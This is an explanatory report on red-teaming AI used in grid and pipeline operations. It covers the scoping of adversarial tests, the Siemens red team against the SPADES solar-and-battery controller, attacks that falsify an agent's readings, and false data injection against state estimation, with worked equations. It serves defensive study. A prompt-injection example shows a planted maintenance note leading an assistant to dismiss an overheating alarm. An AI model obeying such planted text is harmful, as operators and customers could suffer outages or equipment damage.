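# Red-teaming AI systems used in grid and pipeline operations: what adversarial testing covers and what it tends to miss

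## AI in grid and pipeline operations, and how an adversarial test is scoped

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission, within an agreed scope, to find out how it fails. Electric utilities and pipeline companies now use AI models to forecast demand, look for early signs of a failing transformer, adjust equipment, or summarize paperwork for the people on shift. Older forms of red teaming did not consider such models. An attacker can sometimes make a model produce a wrong output without breaking into any computer, and that output can contribute to a blackout or a wrecked machine.

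Nobody has a full count of these models. In September 2026 New York's utility regulator ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* reported that the regulator did so because the extent of AI in the utilities' operations "remains unclear".

### From the sensor to the control room

Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment such as breakers, valves and compressors. Engineers usually describe it as a stack of levels, as do CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, in their joint guidance on AI in OT. The bottom level consists of field devices, which are sensors that measure voltage, pressure or temperature and actuators that move something. Local controllers are on the next level, and each regulates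 one process automatically. A protective relay, for example, can trip a breaker in a fraction of a second when it detects a dangerous current, with no human command. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is above the controllers and brings field measurements to a control room and carries commands back. Historians, which are databases of past readings, are on the level above SCADA, and the business network is at the top.

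Grid operators rarely work from raw readings alone, because measurements contain errors and arrive at different rates. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory white paper on transmission and distribution companies, gives the example of fast voltage sensors that report 30 times a second, SCADA readings that come every four seconds and weather data that come every five minutes. Software therefore uses these measurements to calculate the most likely voltages and flows on the network, a process called state estimation. The operator acts on the result, perhaps by opening a breaker or asking a power plant for more output. Gas control rooms work in much the same way with pressures and flows, though problems there often take minutes or hours to develop.

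Frequency on a 60-hertz grid normally stays very close to 60 hertz, and Stewart and colleagues point out that a model has to treat a drop of 0.2 hertz as a major event, not as noise. A falsified reading can therefore do harm without looking implausible.

### What operational AI can affect

Stewart and colleagues sort grid AI by task into detection, prediction, control and business uses. Asking what a wrong output can affect is more useful for planning an adversarial test.

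AI models that monitor or forecast affect equipment only when someone acts on their output. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, announced in September 2026 that it would use Google's WeatherNext 2, an AI model that forecasts weather up to 15 days ahead, to improve its forecasts of electricity demand. Its finance chief, Tami Wilson, told reporters that a one-degree change in the forecast can move demand by about 100 megawatts, and that a shortfall on a very cold or hot day could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. She also said that people would remain accountable. An attacker who manipulated the forecast would have to act through the utility's purchasing and scheduling decisions.

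Models that schedule maintenance direct crews and spare parts. Many of them estimate remaining useful life, the predicted time until a machine needs repair or replacement. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive in 2026 that it uses AI to identify equipment problems before they affect customers. It did not say that the tool could operate equipment. Entergy Louisiana's system uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failure, and Stewart and colleagues relay a report that it has prevented 536 outages. But they present it as an example of closed-loop optimisation, because it reportedly reroutes power automatically as well as sending out crews. A test plan based only on the label "predictive maintenance" would miss the automatic rerouting.

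Controllers that adjust devices affect operations most directly. The clearest recent example of one working alone comes from a gas treatment plant rather than a grid or pipeline. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) reports that several agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) directly control the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa, the supplier, trained them on a simulator of the plant and brought them into service in three phases. It also integrated them with the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the solvent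 that absorbs the acid gases).

The published cases from pipelines and grids are more cautious. TC Energy, a North American pipeline company, runs an optimiser that checks the configuration of every compressor station in its US network every 15 minutes. When it finds a setup that would burn less fuel, a gas control supervisor must validate the change before it is made, according to *Natural gas pipeline operator drives major emissions reductions with AI-powered compression optimization*, an account by the supplier AVEVA. Stewart and colleagues write that the industry still approaches fully autonomous grid optimisation cautiously. However, smaller-scale automation is being added at the edges of the network. Modern relays are incorporating AI features to automate certain controls, according to Huffman's *TAIGR* (2025), an article from the same laboratory. Itron, a meter manufacturer, is adding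 Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, and voltage optimisation is one of the possible uses.

The newest systems are language-model assistants, which advise operators or call other software tools. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, has been piloting one called Genie to help process the hundreds of outage requests it receives each day. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes several agents: one extracts keywords from the requests and their free-form notes, another searches for similar past outages, and others compile nightly reports. Operators review Genie's recommendations, and it cannot approve an outage by itself. In July 2025 operators were testing four agents one at a time, and the supplier hoped to have them inside CAISO's outage software by December.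 CAISO's chief executive still called the project a pilot at the end of that year in *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (Mainzer, 2025).

Some suppliers offer AI for control as well as advice. Atmos' *Empowering pipeline operators with AI‑driven simulations* advertises a language-model adviser for pipeline control rooms that checks each recommendation against a hydraulic simulation and can also supply setpoints (target values for equipment) for fully autonomous control. This product claim is not evidence that any pipeline runs this way. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology (OT).

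Testers need to know more than whether each of these systems can act without a person. A supervisor who approves a recommendation every 15 minutes can stop a bad one only if he or she has another way to see that it is wrong. The two agencies warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information whenever the AI misses it.

### One substation alarm under three attacks

Three types of attack recur in tests of these systems, and they differ in when and where the attacker intervenes. A hypothetical case illustrates the difference.

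A substation might have one large transformer that feeds a small town. On a hot afternoon, the cooling fans fail and the oil temperature climbs. A monitoring model compares the temperature with the load and the weather, and raises an alarm. A language-model assistant combines the alarm with recent maintenance notes and recommends moving load to a neighbouring substation and sending a crew. The operator checks the screen and agrees, and the transformer survives.

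An adversarial input is data that an attacker alters to make a deployed model give a wrong output. Here the attacker has gained access to the path between the temperature sensor and the model, and alters that afternoon's readings just enough for the model to class them as normal. In the usual notation, the model f receives readings x, and the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, for which f(x + δ) gives the answer the attacker wants. The limit represents how large the change can be before it is detected, for example by a plausibility check or an operator. The model itself is undamaged and works again when the tampering stops. Power engineers have an older, overlapping term, false data injection, for altering measurements so that the operator's picture of the network is wrong, whether or not AI is involved.

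Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data used to train or retrain the model. Suppose the utility retrains every spring, and somebody has marked a few dozen past overheating episodes as harmless. On the hot afternoon, the alarm stays silent even though every reading is true and nobody is tampering with anything. It will keep failing until the utility finds the bad records and retrains without them. Honest mistakes can have a similar effect. Stewart and colleagues mention maintenance teams whose interventions gradually bias a model towards ignoring outliers. A tester who finds a degraded model therefore has to work out whether the damage was deliberate.

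In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. For example, the sensor readings may be accurate and the monitoring model may raise an alarm on time, but if someone has planted an instruction in a maintenance note, the assistant's summary could attribute the alarm to a faulty sensor and say it can wait until Monday. The attacker needs access only to text that the assistant will read, not to sensors or training records. The possible damage depends on the assistant's permissions. If it can only write summaries, the operator still has the original alarm on another screen, but if it can call tools, it might also close the alarm or draft a switching order.

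Some threat lists omit prompt injection. The white paper by Stewart and colleagues bases its risk analysis on ten attack types from the general machine-learning list published by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks. That list begins with input manipulation and data poisoning but does not include prompt injection, which the white paper mentions elsewhere. OWASP keeps a separate list for language-model applications. A utility that worked through only the general list would test its forecasting models thoroughly but would hardly test its assistants.

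### Five choices that scope a test

Stewart and colleagues note in their list of operational risks that there is no standard way to test AI for safe use on the grid under all scenarios. Each red team therefore has to decide what to attack, what powers to assume the attacker has, where to run the attack, how to measure the damage and what to leave alone. Two teams that decide differently about the same transformer can publish results that seem to contradict each other.

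An adversarial test can target the model alone, the application around it, or the whole operation. Suppose a team feeds the monitoring model altered readings from 100 transformer overheating episodes, and the model misses 40 of them. The attack's success rate against the model is 40 per cent. If the rest of the application includes a high-temperature alarm on a separate sensor, and that alarm catches 35 of the 40, the success rate against the application is 5 per cent. Including operators and protective relays may lower the rate further or change the consequence, since a relay that disconnects the transformer in time protects it but can black out the town. Each result is correct for the target tested. A narrow test can also understate the harm. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms distract operators and lead to further human error, so an attack that floods the control room with false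 alarms could do real damage while scoring zero in a test that counts only missed faults.

The second choice is the threat model, the test's assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In a white-box test, the attacker has the model's internal workings and can calculate the most damaging change directly, so the results come closer to a worst case. In a black-box test, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, so the results better reflect what an outsider with limited means could do. The attacker's reach matters at least as much, such as whether they can alter one sensor or all of them, current readings or past records, a maintenance note or the assistant's own settings. Testers should also say whether they assume an adaptive attacker, who changes method after seeing how the system or its defences respond, because a defence that stops a fixed list of attacks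 may do poorly against someone who has studied it.

Commercial arrangements can determine part of a test's scope before testing starts. According to Stewart and colleagues, larger utilities try out AI tools on their own testbeds, while smaller ones tend to buy finished products and often lack the bargaining power to have them adjusted. A utility in that position may have no access to the model's internals and may only be able to commission a black-box test.

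The team then chooses a test environment. The cheapest is a dataset of recorded readings, which the team alters and runs through the model. A simulator adds consequences, since a bad decision at one moment changes the readings at the next. A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real devices to a simulated network, so it includes the timing and quirks of actual relays and controllers. The final option is the live system. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend roughly this order, starting with dedicated test infrastructure, moving to more realistic non-production systems, including hardware in the loop, and using production only after sufficient testing elsewhere. National laboratories maintain full-scale equipment for the later stages.

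Most published work relies on lower-cost testing, and its realism depends on the simulator. Stewart and colleagues put the accumulated inaccuracy of simulated data at around 10 per cent and add that simulations often leave out edge cases found in the field. If the developers trained a model in the same simulator that the red team uses, training and testing share the same gaps, and the test will miss attacks that exploit them.

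Studies differ most in how they measure harm. Many measure only the model's error rate. Stewart and colleagues propose broader criteria, including the size and duration of an outage, danger to people, damage to equipment, cost, loss of data, and how well staff can still reason about their own system. Some of these can be converted into figures that utilities already report. If the hypothetical transformer fails and 4,000 customers lose power for 90 minutes, the outage totals 360,000 customer-minutes. For a utility with 200,000 customers, that adds 1.8 minutes to the average yearly interruption per customer (SAIDI). An engineer can weigh those 1.8 minutes against the price of a second temperature sensor, but cannot do the same with a 40 per cent attack success rate alone.

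In their worked examples, they put predictive maintenance in the lowest consequence class, fault location in between, and autonomous grid control in the highest, but they caution that the same use could rank differently at another utility. Entergy's system predicts failures and reportedly also reroutes power, so it seems to belong in both the lowest and highest classes. Measuring anything after the event is also difficult. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why. Without such records, a red team could see that the alarm did not sound but be unable to say which reading or note had suppressed it.

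The last part of the scope is the list of exclusions, which often gets little space in test reports. A team may agree not to touch live equipment, deceive staff or enter the supplier's cloud service, or it may agree to stop after two weeks. Most such limits are sensible, since an unrestricted test could black out a real town, but they also limit what can be concluded from the result. If the testers of the invented substation never tested the supplier's software updates, a clean report is not evidence that those updates are secure.

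### Red teaming and its neighbours

Several other kinds of test go by similar names or appear in the same reports. At the invented substation they would pursue different questions.

| Activity | What the testers examine | Question at the substation |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming of AI | How a model, and the decisions that rest on it, hold up against someone trying to cause a wrong output | Can an attacker hide an overheating transformer from the monitoring model? |
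| Penetration testing | Whether an intruder can get into computers, accounts and networks | Can an intruder reach the SCADA servers from the office network? |
| Accuracy testing | How often the model errs on ordinary data, with no attacker | How many of last summer's overheating episodes did the model miss? |
| Tests with AI as the attacker | How well an AI system breaks into things, or how well defences stop it | Can an AI agent find a way into the substation's network? |

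Penetration testing and AI red teaming overlap in practice because an attacker who wants to alter sensor readings usually has to break in first. A penetration tester can stop after gaining access and report the vulnerability, while an AI red team may assume that access and start from there. It may also test attacks that require no break-in, such as one by a contractor who is authorized to file maintenance notes.

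Accuracy testing is easy to mistake for security testing. A model that classifies 99 per cent of last summer's readings correctly has done well on cases produced by weather and wear, but an attacker chooses the cases and will look for ones like the 1 per cent it got wrong. CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish the two in their example of a monitored maintenance system, which lists AI red teaming separately from the statistical checks for outliers in the model's predictions.

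Tests that use AI as the attacker have drawn much attention as models have become better at hacking. They measure a threat to every utility, including those that run no AI. A utility that passes such a test learns something about its network defences, but not whether altering a few temperature readings would stop its monitoring model from raising an alarm on a hot afternoon.

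## The Siemens red team against a learning controller for solar panels and batteries

Between 2020 and 2023, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California developed an AI controller to limit the damage when someone hijacks solar panels and batteries on a local grid. As part of the project, called SPADES, a team from Siemens tried to defeat the controller. The lab's final report, *Supervisory Parameter Adjustment for Distribution Energy Storage (SPADES)* (2023), includes the red team's own reports as an appendix, and these do not always match the developers' conclusions.

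### How the controller counters an attack

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, and an inverter converts it into the alternating current that the grid uses. Modern inverters also help keep the voltage steady. Each one measures the local voltage and uses a preset curve to set how much power it feeds in and how much reactive power it supplies or absorbs. Reactive power delivers no net energy, but it raises or lowers the voltage nearby.

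Suppliers can change these curves remotely and in bulk. In Hawaii, for example, utilities and a supplier updated 800,000 inverters in a single day (Arnold, Ngo and colleagues, 2022, *Adam-based Augmented Random Search for Control Policies*). An intruder with the same access could slightly shift the curves of many inverters. No single device would look suspicious, but together they could make the voltage oscillate or push the three phases of the supply out of balance.

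The SPADES controller responds by adjusting the inverters that the attacker has not reached. In the version that Arnold and colleagues describe, it receives the worst oscillation and imbalance on the network, the voltage on each phase, the spare reactive capacity and its own previous action. It can shift the healthy inverters' curves by up to a tenth of the nominal voltage in either direction. The controller learned to do this by reinforcement learning. Its reward was lower when there was more oscillation or imbalance, when adjustments were large or frequent, and when solar power was wasted. It was trained on a simulated 37-node network in 700-second runs. In each run, an attack began at second 200, and the attacker controlled between 10 and 40 per cent of the inverter capacity.

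The controller responds to abnormal conditions without looking for an intruder. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation* (2020), describes the approach as "agnostic to the cause of the abnormal conditions", so the controller should respond to a software fault the same way it responds to an attack. But it relies on the inverters it controls being healthy.

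Most of the published results concern voltage imbalance. The imbalance at a point is the largest difference between any of the three phase voltages and their mean, divided by that mean. Phases at 117, 120 and 123 volts have a mean of 120 and a largest difference of 3, so the imbalance is 2.5 per cent. Imbalance causes disproportionately large differences in current inside three-phase motors, which can overheat and burn out their windings.

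### The Ocracoke experiment

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory first tried the controller in what it called hardware-in-the-loop experiments, modelled on Ocracoke, a tourist island off North Carolina. A single power line connects the island to the mainland. The island also has a 3-megawatt diesel generator and a half-megawatt battery, which carries the load for the roughly ten minutes the generator needs to start.

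The first experiment re-created the afternoon of 26 August 2011, as Hurricane Irene approached. At 16:00 the storm damages a section of line, and local batteries support the area that lost supply. An attacker then switches off all the distributed batteries on one phase, which causes a large imbalance. The controller uses spare inverter capacity in the other batteries to supply reactive power on one phase and absorb it on another. The laboratory's voltage plots show a clear improvement, but the report does not quantify it.

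The number comes from a second experiment, in which a similar attack hit while the batteries were reducing the island's peak demand. With the controller running, both the worst and the average imbalance fell by about one percentage point, or roughly 1.2 volts on a 120-volt supply. The batteries kept reducing the peak as before.

The experiment used real equipment only for measurements. Rooftop solar panels at the laboratory provided the solar output, and readings from Tesla Powerwall batteries set an upper limit on the reactive power that the simulated batteries could provide. The attack, the batteries that responded to the controller, and the grid, a standard 37-node test network, existed only in software. The laboratory simulated the batteries' response because its Powerwalls could not accept reactive-power commands. Since the controller never operated a physical device, the experiment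 could not reveal the delays and quirks of real inverters.

No red team took part either. The developers chose the attack, and it was of a kind they had designed the controller to handle. The original plan for the project, valued at about $3.2 million, included a red-team experiment at the same hardware facility in autumn 2022 (Arnold, 2020, *Supervisory Parameter Adjustment for Distribution Energy Storage (SPADES)*, presentation), but Siemens ran its attacks only in simulation.

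### How Siemens searched for attacks

*AI-based Identification of Most Critical Cyberattacks in Industrial Systems* (Leao, Vempati and colleagues, 2023) describes software that Siemens wrote to search automatically for damaging attacks. The simulated attacker starts outside the network with a fixed budget of effort. Every action uses some of that budget, whether it gains access to a device, exploits a weakness in it or disturbs the grid, and the attack ends when too little remains for another action.

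Specialists in penetration testing, industrial security and power systems estimated the effort each action would take. They scored the actions anonymously, saw a summary of each other's scores and scored them again. For one type of action, their first estimates ranged from 12 to 15 on a 20-point scale, and they settled on 14. Siemens also examined sample equipment to get a sense of the effort involved. The red team's closest contact with real equipment was a test on a small commercial solar and battery system. Siemens testers made the remote management software show that generation was off when it was on, which caused the batteries to discharge.

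The red team searched for attacks using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of actions. The software picks a promising branch, adds one action, completes the attack with random actions until the budget runs out, and simulates the grid to measure the harm. It then uses the result to update the score of each branch along the path. Over thousands of rounds, the search concentrates on branches that did harm but still occasionally tries others. A real attacker using this method would need an accurate simulation of the target network, so the budget limits the attacker's actions much more than its knowledge.

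Leao and colleagues ran nine searches on a simulated power network with 246 connection points, made from two copies of a standard test feeder. The network had solar panels throughout, three battery systems, and a communications network with 91 load controllers and 91 solar inverters. The simulation covered 9 a.m. to 1 p.m.

The most damaging attack entered through an exposed network link and sent false data to four controllers. The other eight attacks all entered through load controllers, and five of them used the same one of the 91 load controllers. That controller looked no different from the others until the simulation showed what an attack there would do to the grid, so an ordinary network security review would probably have missed its importance.

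The two accounts differ on what the search was trying to damage. The main SPADES report lists lost supply, voltage oscillation and voltage imbalance among the harms the search tried to maximise. According to the Siemens appendix, Siemens decided not to pursue oscillation because it would have needed a type of simulation that the company's grid software handled poorly. Siemens also did not explicitly consider lost supply, because that would have required a detailed model of the relays and other protective equipment that disconnect lines and customers. In the nine searches, the attacker tried to minimise the score (1 − VI + SPF)/2, where VI is the worst voltage imbalance on the network and SPF is the power factor at the substation, roughly the share of the power flow that does useful work.

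An extra percentage point of imbalance, the amount the controller removed in the Ocracoke experiment, lowers the score by 0.005, while a drop in power factor from 0.98 to 0.93 lowers it by 0.025, five times as much. A search guided by this score could therefore do well mainly by worsening the power factor, which is not part of the reward that Arnold and colleagues used to train their controller. Power factor still matters to utilities, since most of them pay penalties when it leaves the permitted range.

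### Where the controller failed

Siemens found attacks that the controller was ineffective against. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory says the major conclusion of the red-team work is that the controller performed worse outside its training set. In its example, an attack periodically changed the settings of the hijacked devices, and the imbalance kept growing because the controller could not reduce it.

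The training method may explain this. In the runs Arnold and colleagues describe, a single attack starts at second 200, and the controller has 500 seconds to deal with it. A controller can do well in such runs by finding one good setting and staying near it. An attacker who keeps changing the problem can make each setting wrong soon after the controller finds it. The SPADES report does not say whether the attack reacted to the controller's moves or followed a timetable. If it followed a timetable, an adaptive attacker might do even better.

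The report describes the failure in one passage as involving attack scenarios outside the training set, and in another as involving networks other than the one used for training. Developers can address the first problem by training on a wider variety of attacks. The second would require each utility to have a controller trained on its own grid, which the laboratory expects would work. But even one utility's network changes as operators open and close switches to route power around faults and repairs. Siemens also included attacks that operate switches, so an attacker could in principle change the network into one the controller was not trained on before doing anything else.

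The small utilities that SPADES hoped to help would also find it hard to train the controller for each network. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA) built the controller into a simulation tool for its members, but the tool lacked the computing power to train new versions. In June 2023 the practical option was to send a network's details to Lawrence Berkeley, which would train the controller and send it back, but the project was about to end.

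Even on a network it was trained on, the controller needs enough uncompromised inverters to counter an attack. The laboratory found it effective against evenly spread attacks on up to about 40 per cent of inverter capacity. Above that level, too little capacity remains to cancel the attack completely, although the controller can still reduce the harm. The training runs also didn't include attacks above 40 per cent.

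There is little evidence for the central finding. The SPADES report illustrates it with one plot and doesn't give the failure rate, the number of attempts or the size of the drop in performance. The nine searches don't supply the missing evidence. As described, their batteries follow ordinary rules for charging and discharging, and neither Siemens nor Leao and colleagues mention a learning controller defending the grid. The figures from these searches measure how much an attack harmed the simulated network, not how often attacks on the AI succeeded.

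The red team's independence was also limited, because the developers helped decide what it would try. Siemens's own reports describe repeated discussions with Lawrence Berkeley about which attacks to include, how to measure harm and how to build the attacks into the laboratory's simulator, although the main report states that Siemens did not interact with the rest of the project team. The project's leader is also a co-author of the paper on the search. Such cooperation is normal and often useful.

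### What the exercise left out

Siemens tested the controller as a finished product. Its simulated attacker could hijack inverters, batteries, switches, voltage regulators and the links between them, but could not corrupt the controller's training data, alter the trained model or tamper with the software that runs it. Training controllers at Lawrence Berkeley and sending them back to utilities would have given an attacker several opportunities to interfere. For example, an attacker could falsify the network description so that the controller was trained for the wrong grid, or replace the finished file on its way to the utility.

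The red team also ruled out attacks that split the grid into islands, because the project's attack simulations did not support islanded operation. This exclusion is awkward because the storm experiment on Ocracoke was about a section of grid running on its own supply. A grid in that state has less equipment to correct a disturbance, and nobody tested how the controller would perform there against an attacker searching for weaknesses.

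Computing time limited the rest of the testing. Each of the nine searches took between 21 and 103 hours, and all of them used the same attack budget. For comparison, Leao and colleagues generated 504,217 random attacks under the same rules, which took 504 hours on a 32-core supercomputer node. Eight of the nine searches produced an attack more harmful than 93 to 98 per cent of the random ones, and the ninth produced one more harmful than over 99.9 per cent of them.

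These percentages make the searches look more effective than they were. A search that reached the 95th percentile still left about 25,000 random attacks that were worse. The worst of just 100 random attacks would on average fall at about the 99th percentile, and a single core running at the speed of the supercomputer node could simulate that many in a little over three hours. Most of the searches therefore did not come close to the worst attack available, even on the one network they examined.

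Searches with 7,500 iterations scored about the same as those with 2,000, and Leao and colleagues suspect that consistent improvement would take at least ten times as many. At the pace of the slowest runs, one such search would take about six weeks on one processor. Siemens began adapting the software to run on many processors at once, but the project ended before that work was finished. Without the faster version, the searches covered only one network, one level of attacker effort, one measure of harm and one late morning. They can show that certain attacks are dangerous, but an attack's absence from the results is very weak evidence that it is harmless.

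Siemens proposed training the controller on the worst cases found by the search. That could help with the failures outside the training set, provided that the red team kept some attacks out of training and used them for testing. A controller trained on every attack in the test will pass it without necessarily being safer against new ones.

### Falsifying what the agent sees

Siemens's attacker mostly altered what devices on the grid did, so the controller had to respond to real disturbances. An attacker can also leave the grid alone and falsify the readings that the controller receives. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, write that most studies of learning controllers for voltage test only random errors, or attackers who know nothing about the controller's internals. They gave their attacker full access to the model. Of their two attacks,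 the one that caused more voltage violations changed voltage readings by up to 10% of the nominal value and raised the number of violations in a simulated network from 650 to 5,437. They then trained a controller on such falsified readings and report that it kept voltages stable under attack.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a different type of agent, which prevents power lines from overloading by changing how they connect at substations. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but doesn't specify how to measure robustness, and the study proposes a set of measures. The tests used a published, already trained agent on a small 14-bus network in Grid2Op, an open-source grid simulator. The attacks changed only the agent's inputs, not the simulated grid, so any damage came through the agent's decisions.

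The study compared three sources of bad data. The first imitated ordinary faults by making random readings disappear or drift for about half an hour at a time. The second altered every reading at every step to make the controller's preferred action look less attractive, using only the controller's outputs. It changed readings by up to 10 per cent, a limit taken from earlier research which found that state estimation could not detect smaller changes. The third was itself a reinforcement-learning agent, which learned when to attack and which readings to change.

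| Source of bad data | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults | 6 to 34, depending on how often faults occurred | Reward and survival time mostly stayed above 90 per cent of normal |
| Small changes at every step | About 2 | Reward and survival time stayed above 90 per cent of normal |
| Learned attacker | 53 | Reward, survival time and reward per action all fell below 30 per cent of normal |

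Survival time is the number of steps before the simulated grid fails completely. Each step represents five minutes, so a grid that normally runs for 1,000 steps, about three and a half days, would last less than 25 hours under the learned attacker. A tester who had tried only the first two attacks would have found the agent fairly robust. That tester could still have seen a warning sign, because random faults made the agent take many more actions to earn the same reward, and every unnecessary switching operation is undesirable on a real grid.

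Tjhay and colleagues also measured how far the grid drifted from the state it would have been in without the attack, and how long it took to return. The recovery phase averaged 1,057 steps, or nearly four days, after disturbances by the learned attacker. After random faults, it averaged between 288 and 339 steps, depending on how often the faults occurred.

Besides better timing, the learned attacker had the advantage of being able to replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, far beyond the 10 per cent limit on its subtler changes. The study describes its deliberate attacks as designed to escape human notice, but an operator or a basic plausibility check might well catch a busy power line that suddenly reads zero. It is therefore unclear how much of the collapse came from better timing and how much from these cruder false readings.

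Tjhay and colleagues also left out attacks on the agent's reward, model and actions, on the grounds that secure computer systems protect the first two and that OT has high security standards. They did not test these assumptions about the utility. They also envisage a human dispatcher who can reject the agent's recommendations, but in the simulation the agent's choices took effect directly.

### MAGIC, the successor project

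MAGIC, the follow-up to SPADES, addresses some of these gaps. SPADES only countered the effects of an attack, but MAGIC also uses AI to detect which inverters an attacker controls, so that the healthy ones can compensate. Lisa Slaughter of NRECA, in its *Tech Insights Project MAGIC*, gives the hypothetical example of using 70 per cent of the inverters to offset the other 30. The detector is also a new target for attackers, because if it mistakes a hijacked inverter for a healthy one, the defence will rely on a device the attacker controls.

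The plans include testing the AI itself. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Mitigation via Analytics for Inverter-Grid Cybersecurity (MAGIC)* lists five project objectives, including software to assess the security of the detection and defence algorithms. NLR, the national laboratory formerly known as NREL, is developing a structured red-teaming framework with Cornell Tech, according to its *Security of Artificial Intelligence*, last updated in February 2026. Testers will work with the AI's developers in a controlled environment and use adversarial methods to look for flaws in each model. NLR's *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* places the exercises in the laboratory's cyber range, one of the newer federal testbeds.

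The roles have changed since SPADES. NRECA describes NREL as the attacker and algorithms from Cornell and the University of Central Florida as the defence, so Cornell is helping to design the red-teaming framework and also building some of what it will test. Siemens, the attacker in SPADES, now supplies part of the target. NRECA's *MAGIC Project* sets out a plan to run the algorithms on Siemens's commercial microgrid management system, with hardware in the loop. In February 2026 NLR still listed that hardware testing for the project's second phase. MAGIC was due to run through 2026, and these accounts give its plans and methods but no red-team results.

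## False measurements and the models that monitor the grid

State estimation can miss coordinated errors far larger than the 10 per cent limit in Tjhay and colleagues' tests. In 2009 three computer scientists proved that an attacker who changes the right combination of readings can shift the operator's estimate of the grid's state by any amount without triggering the standard alarm. Much of the later work on AI for grid monitoring tries either to fix this weakness or to exploit it.

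### How a control room checks its measurements

Engineers call the voltages at all of a grid's buses its state. Buses are the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet. A control room usually has more measurements than it needs to calculate the state. Because several meters provide information about each voltage, the control room can check their readings against one another.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe this check with a linear model:

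z = Hx + e

Here z lists the m meter readings, x lists the n unknowns, and e lists the meter errors. The matrix H has one row for each meter and converts any state into the readings that perfect meters would show. The layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines determine H.

The estimation software looks for the state that fits all the readings best. It adds up the squared differences between the actual and expected readings, gives accurate meters more weight, and finds the state with the smallest total. This weighted least-squares estimate is

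x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W is a diagonal matrix that contains one divided by the variance of each meter's error. A meter with half the typical error of another therefore counts four times as much.

The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the measurements and the fitted values. A broken meter's readings are inconsistent with those of the meters around it, which makes the residual large, so the software raises an alarm when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold. If meter errors follow a bell curve, the weighted sum of squared residuals follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. Engineers choose a tolerable rate of false alarms and use this distribution to calculate the threshold.

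Suppose three meters, each with a typical error of 1 megawatt, measure the same power flow and read 100, 101 and 99 megawatts. The flow is the only unknown, so H is a column of three ones and the formula reduces to an ordinary average, which is 100. The residuals are 0, 1 and −1, and their squares add up to 2. The threshold for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is about 6, so there is no alarm.

An attacker now adds 10 to the first reading. The average of 110, 101 and 99 is 103.3, the squared residuals add up to about 69, and the alarm goes off. If the attacker instead adds 10 to all three readings, giving 110, 111 and 109, the operator's estimate rises to 110, which is 10 per cent too high. But the residuals are still 0, 1 and −1, their squares still add up to 2, and the alarm does not go off.

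Altering only some of the necessary readings doesn't help the attacker. Adding 10 to the first two readings raises the total to about 89, which is higher than when only the first is altered.

### Errors that agree with each other

Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that the attack on all three meters has a counterpart on any grid that fits the linear model. The attacker picks any list of errors c to introduce into the state and adds Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

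(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, however large c is. Power engineers had more elaborate methods for finding several bad readings that are consistent with one another, but those methods first used the same residual to decide whether anything was wrong.

The share of possible errors that escape the test depends on the number of spare measurements. *GenAI-FDIA* (2026), a study of attacks produced by generative models, uses a standard 14-bus test network with 54 measurements and 13 unknown voltage angles. An attacker can shift the readings in 13 independent directions without changing the residual, and the test covers the other 41. In the three-meter example, there is one such direction, and the test covers the other two.

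An attacker may need to alter only a few meters on a large grid, because each bus connects to few others. Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated attacks on standard networks of 9 to 300 buses. In the largest, which had 1,122 meters, the attacker could in most cases plant a chosen error in one unknown by altering just 10.

The attack is still difficult, because the attacker needs H and must be able to alter the right readings before the estimator uses them. A longer version of the paper, *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011), discusses these obstacles more openly. A grid's configuration changes frequently with maintenance and unexpected outages, and normally only the control centre has the current one. Many meters are in substations with physical protection, and an experienced operator may notice that something is wrong. The linear model also loses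 accuracy on large systems.

Operators' estimators generally use the full alternating-current equations, which are not linear. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack designed with the linear model against a full estimator. The estimator's residual test flagged the attack until the attacker knew at least about half the grid's layout. But an attacker who knew the exact equations could still submit the readings that a different, physically valid state would produce. On a 14-bus network, this moved one voltage angle by 4 degrees while the test statistic stayed at 43.6. The same thing happened on a 118-bus network.

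### Detectors that learn what normal looks like

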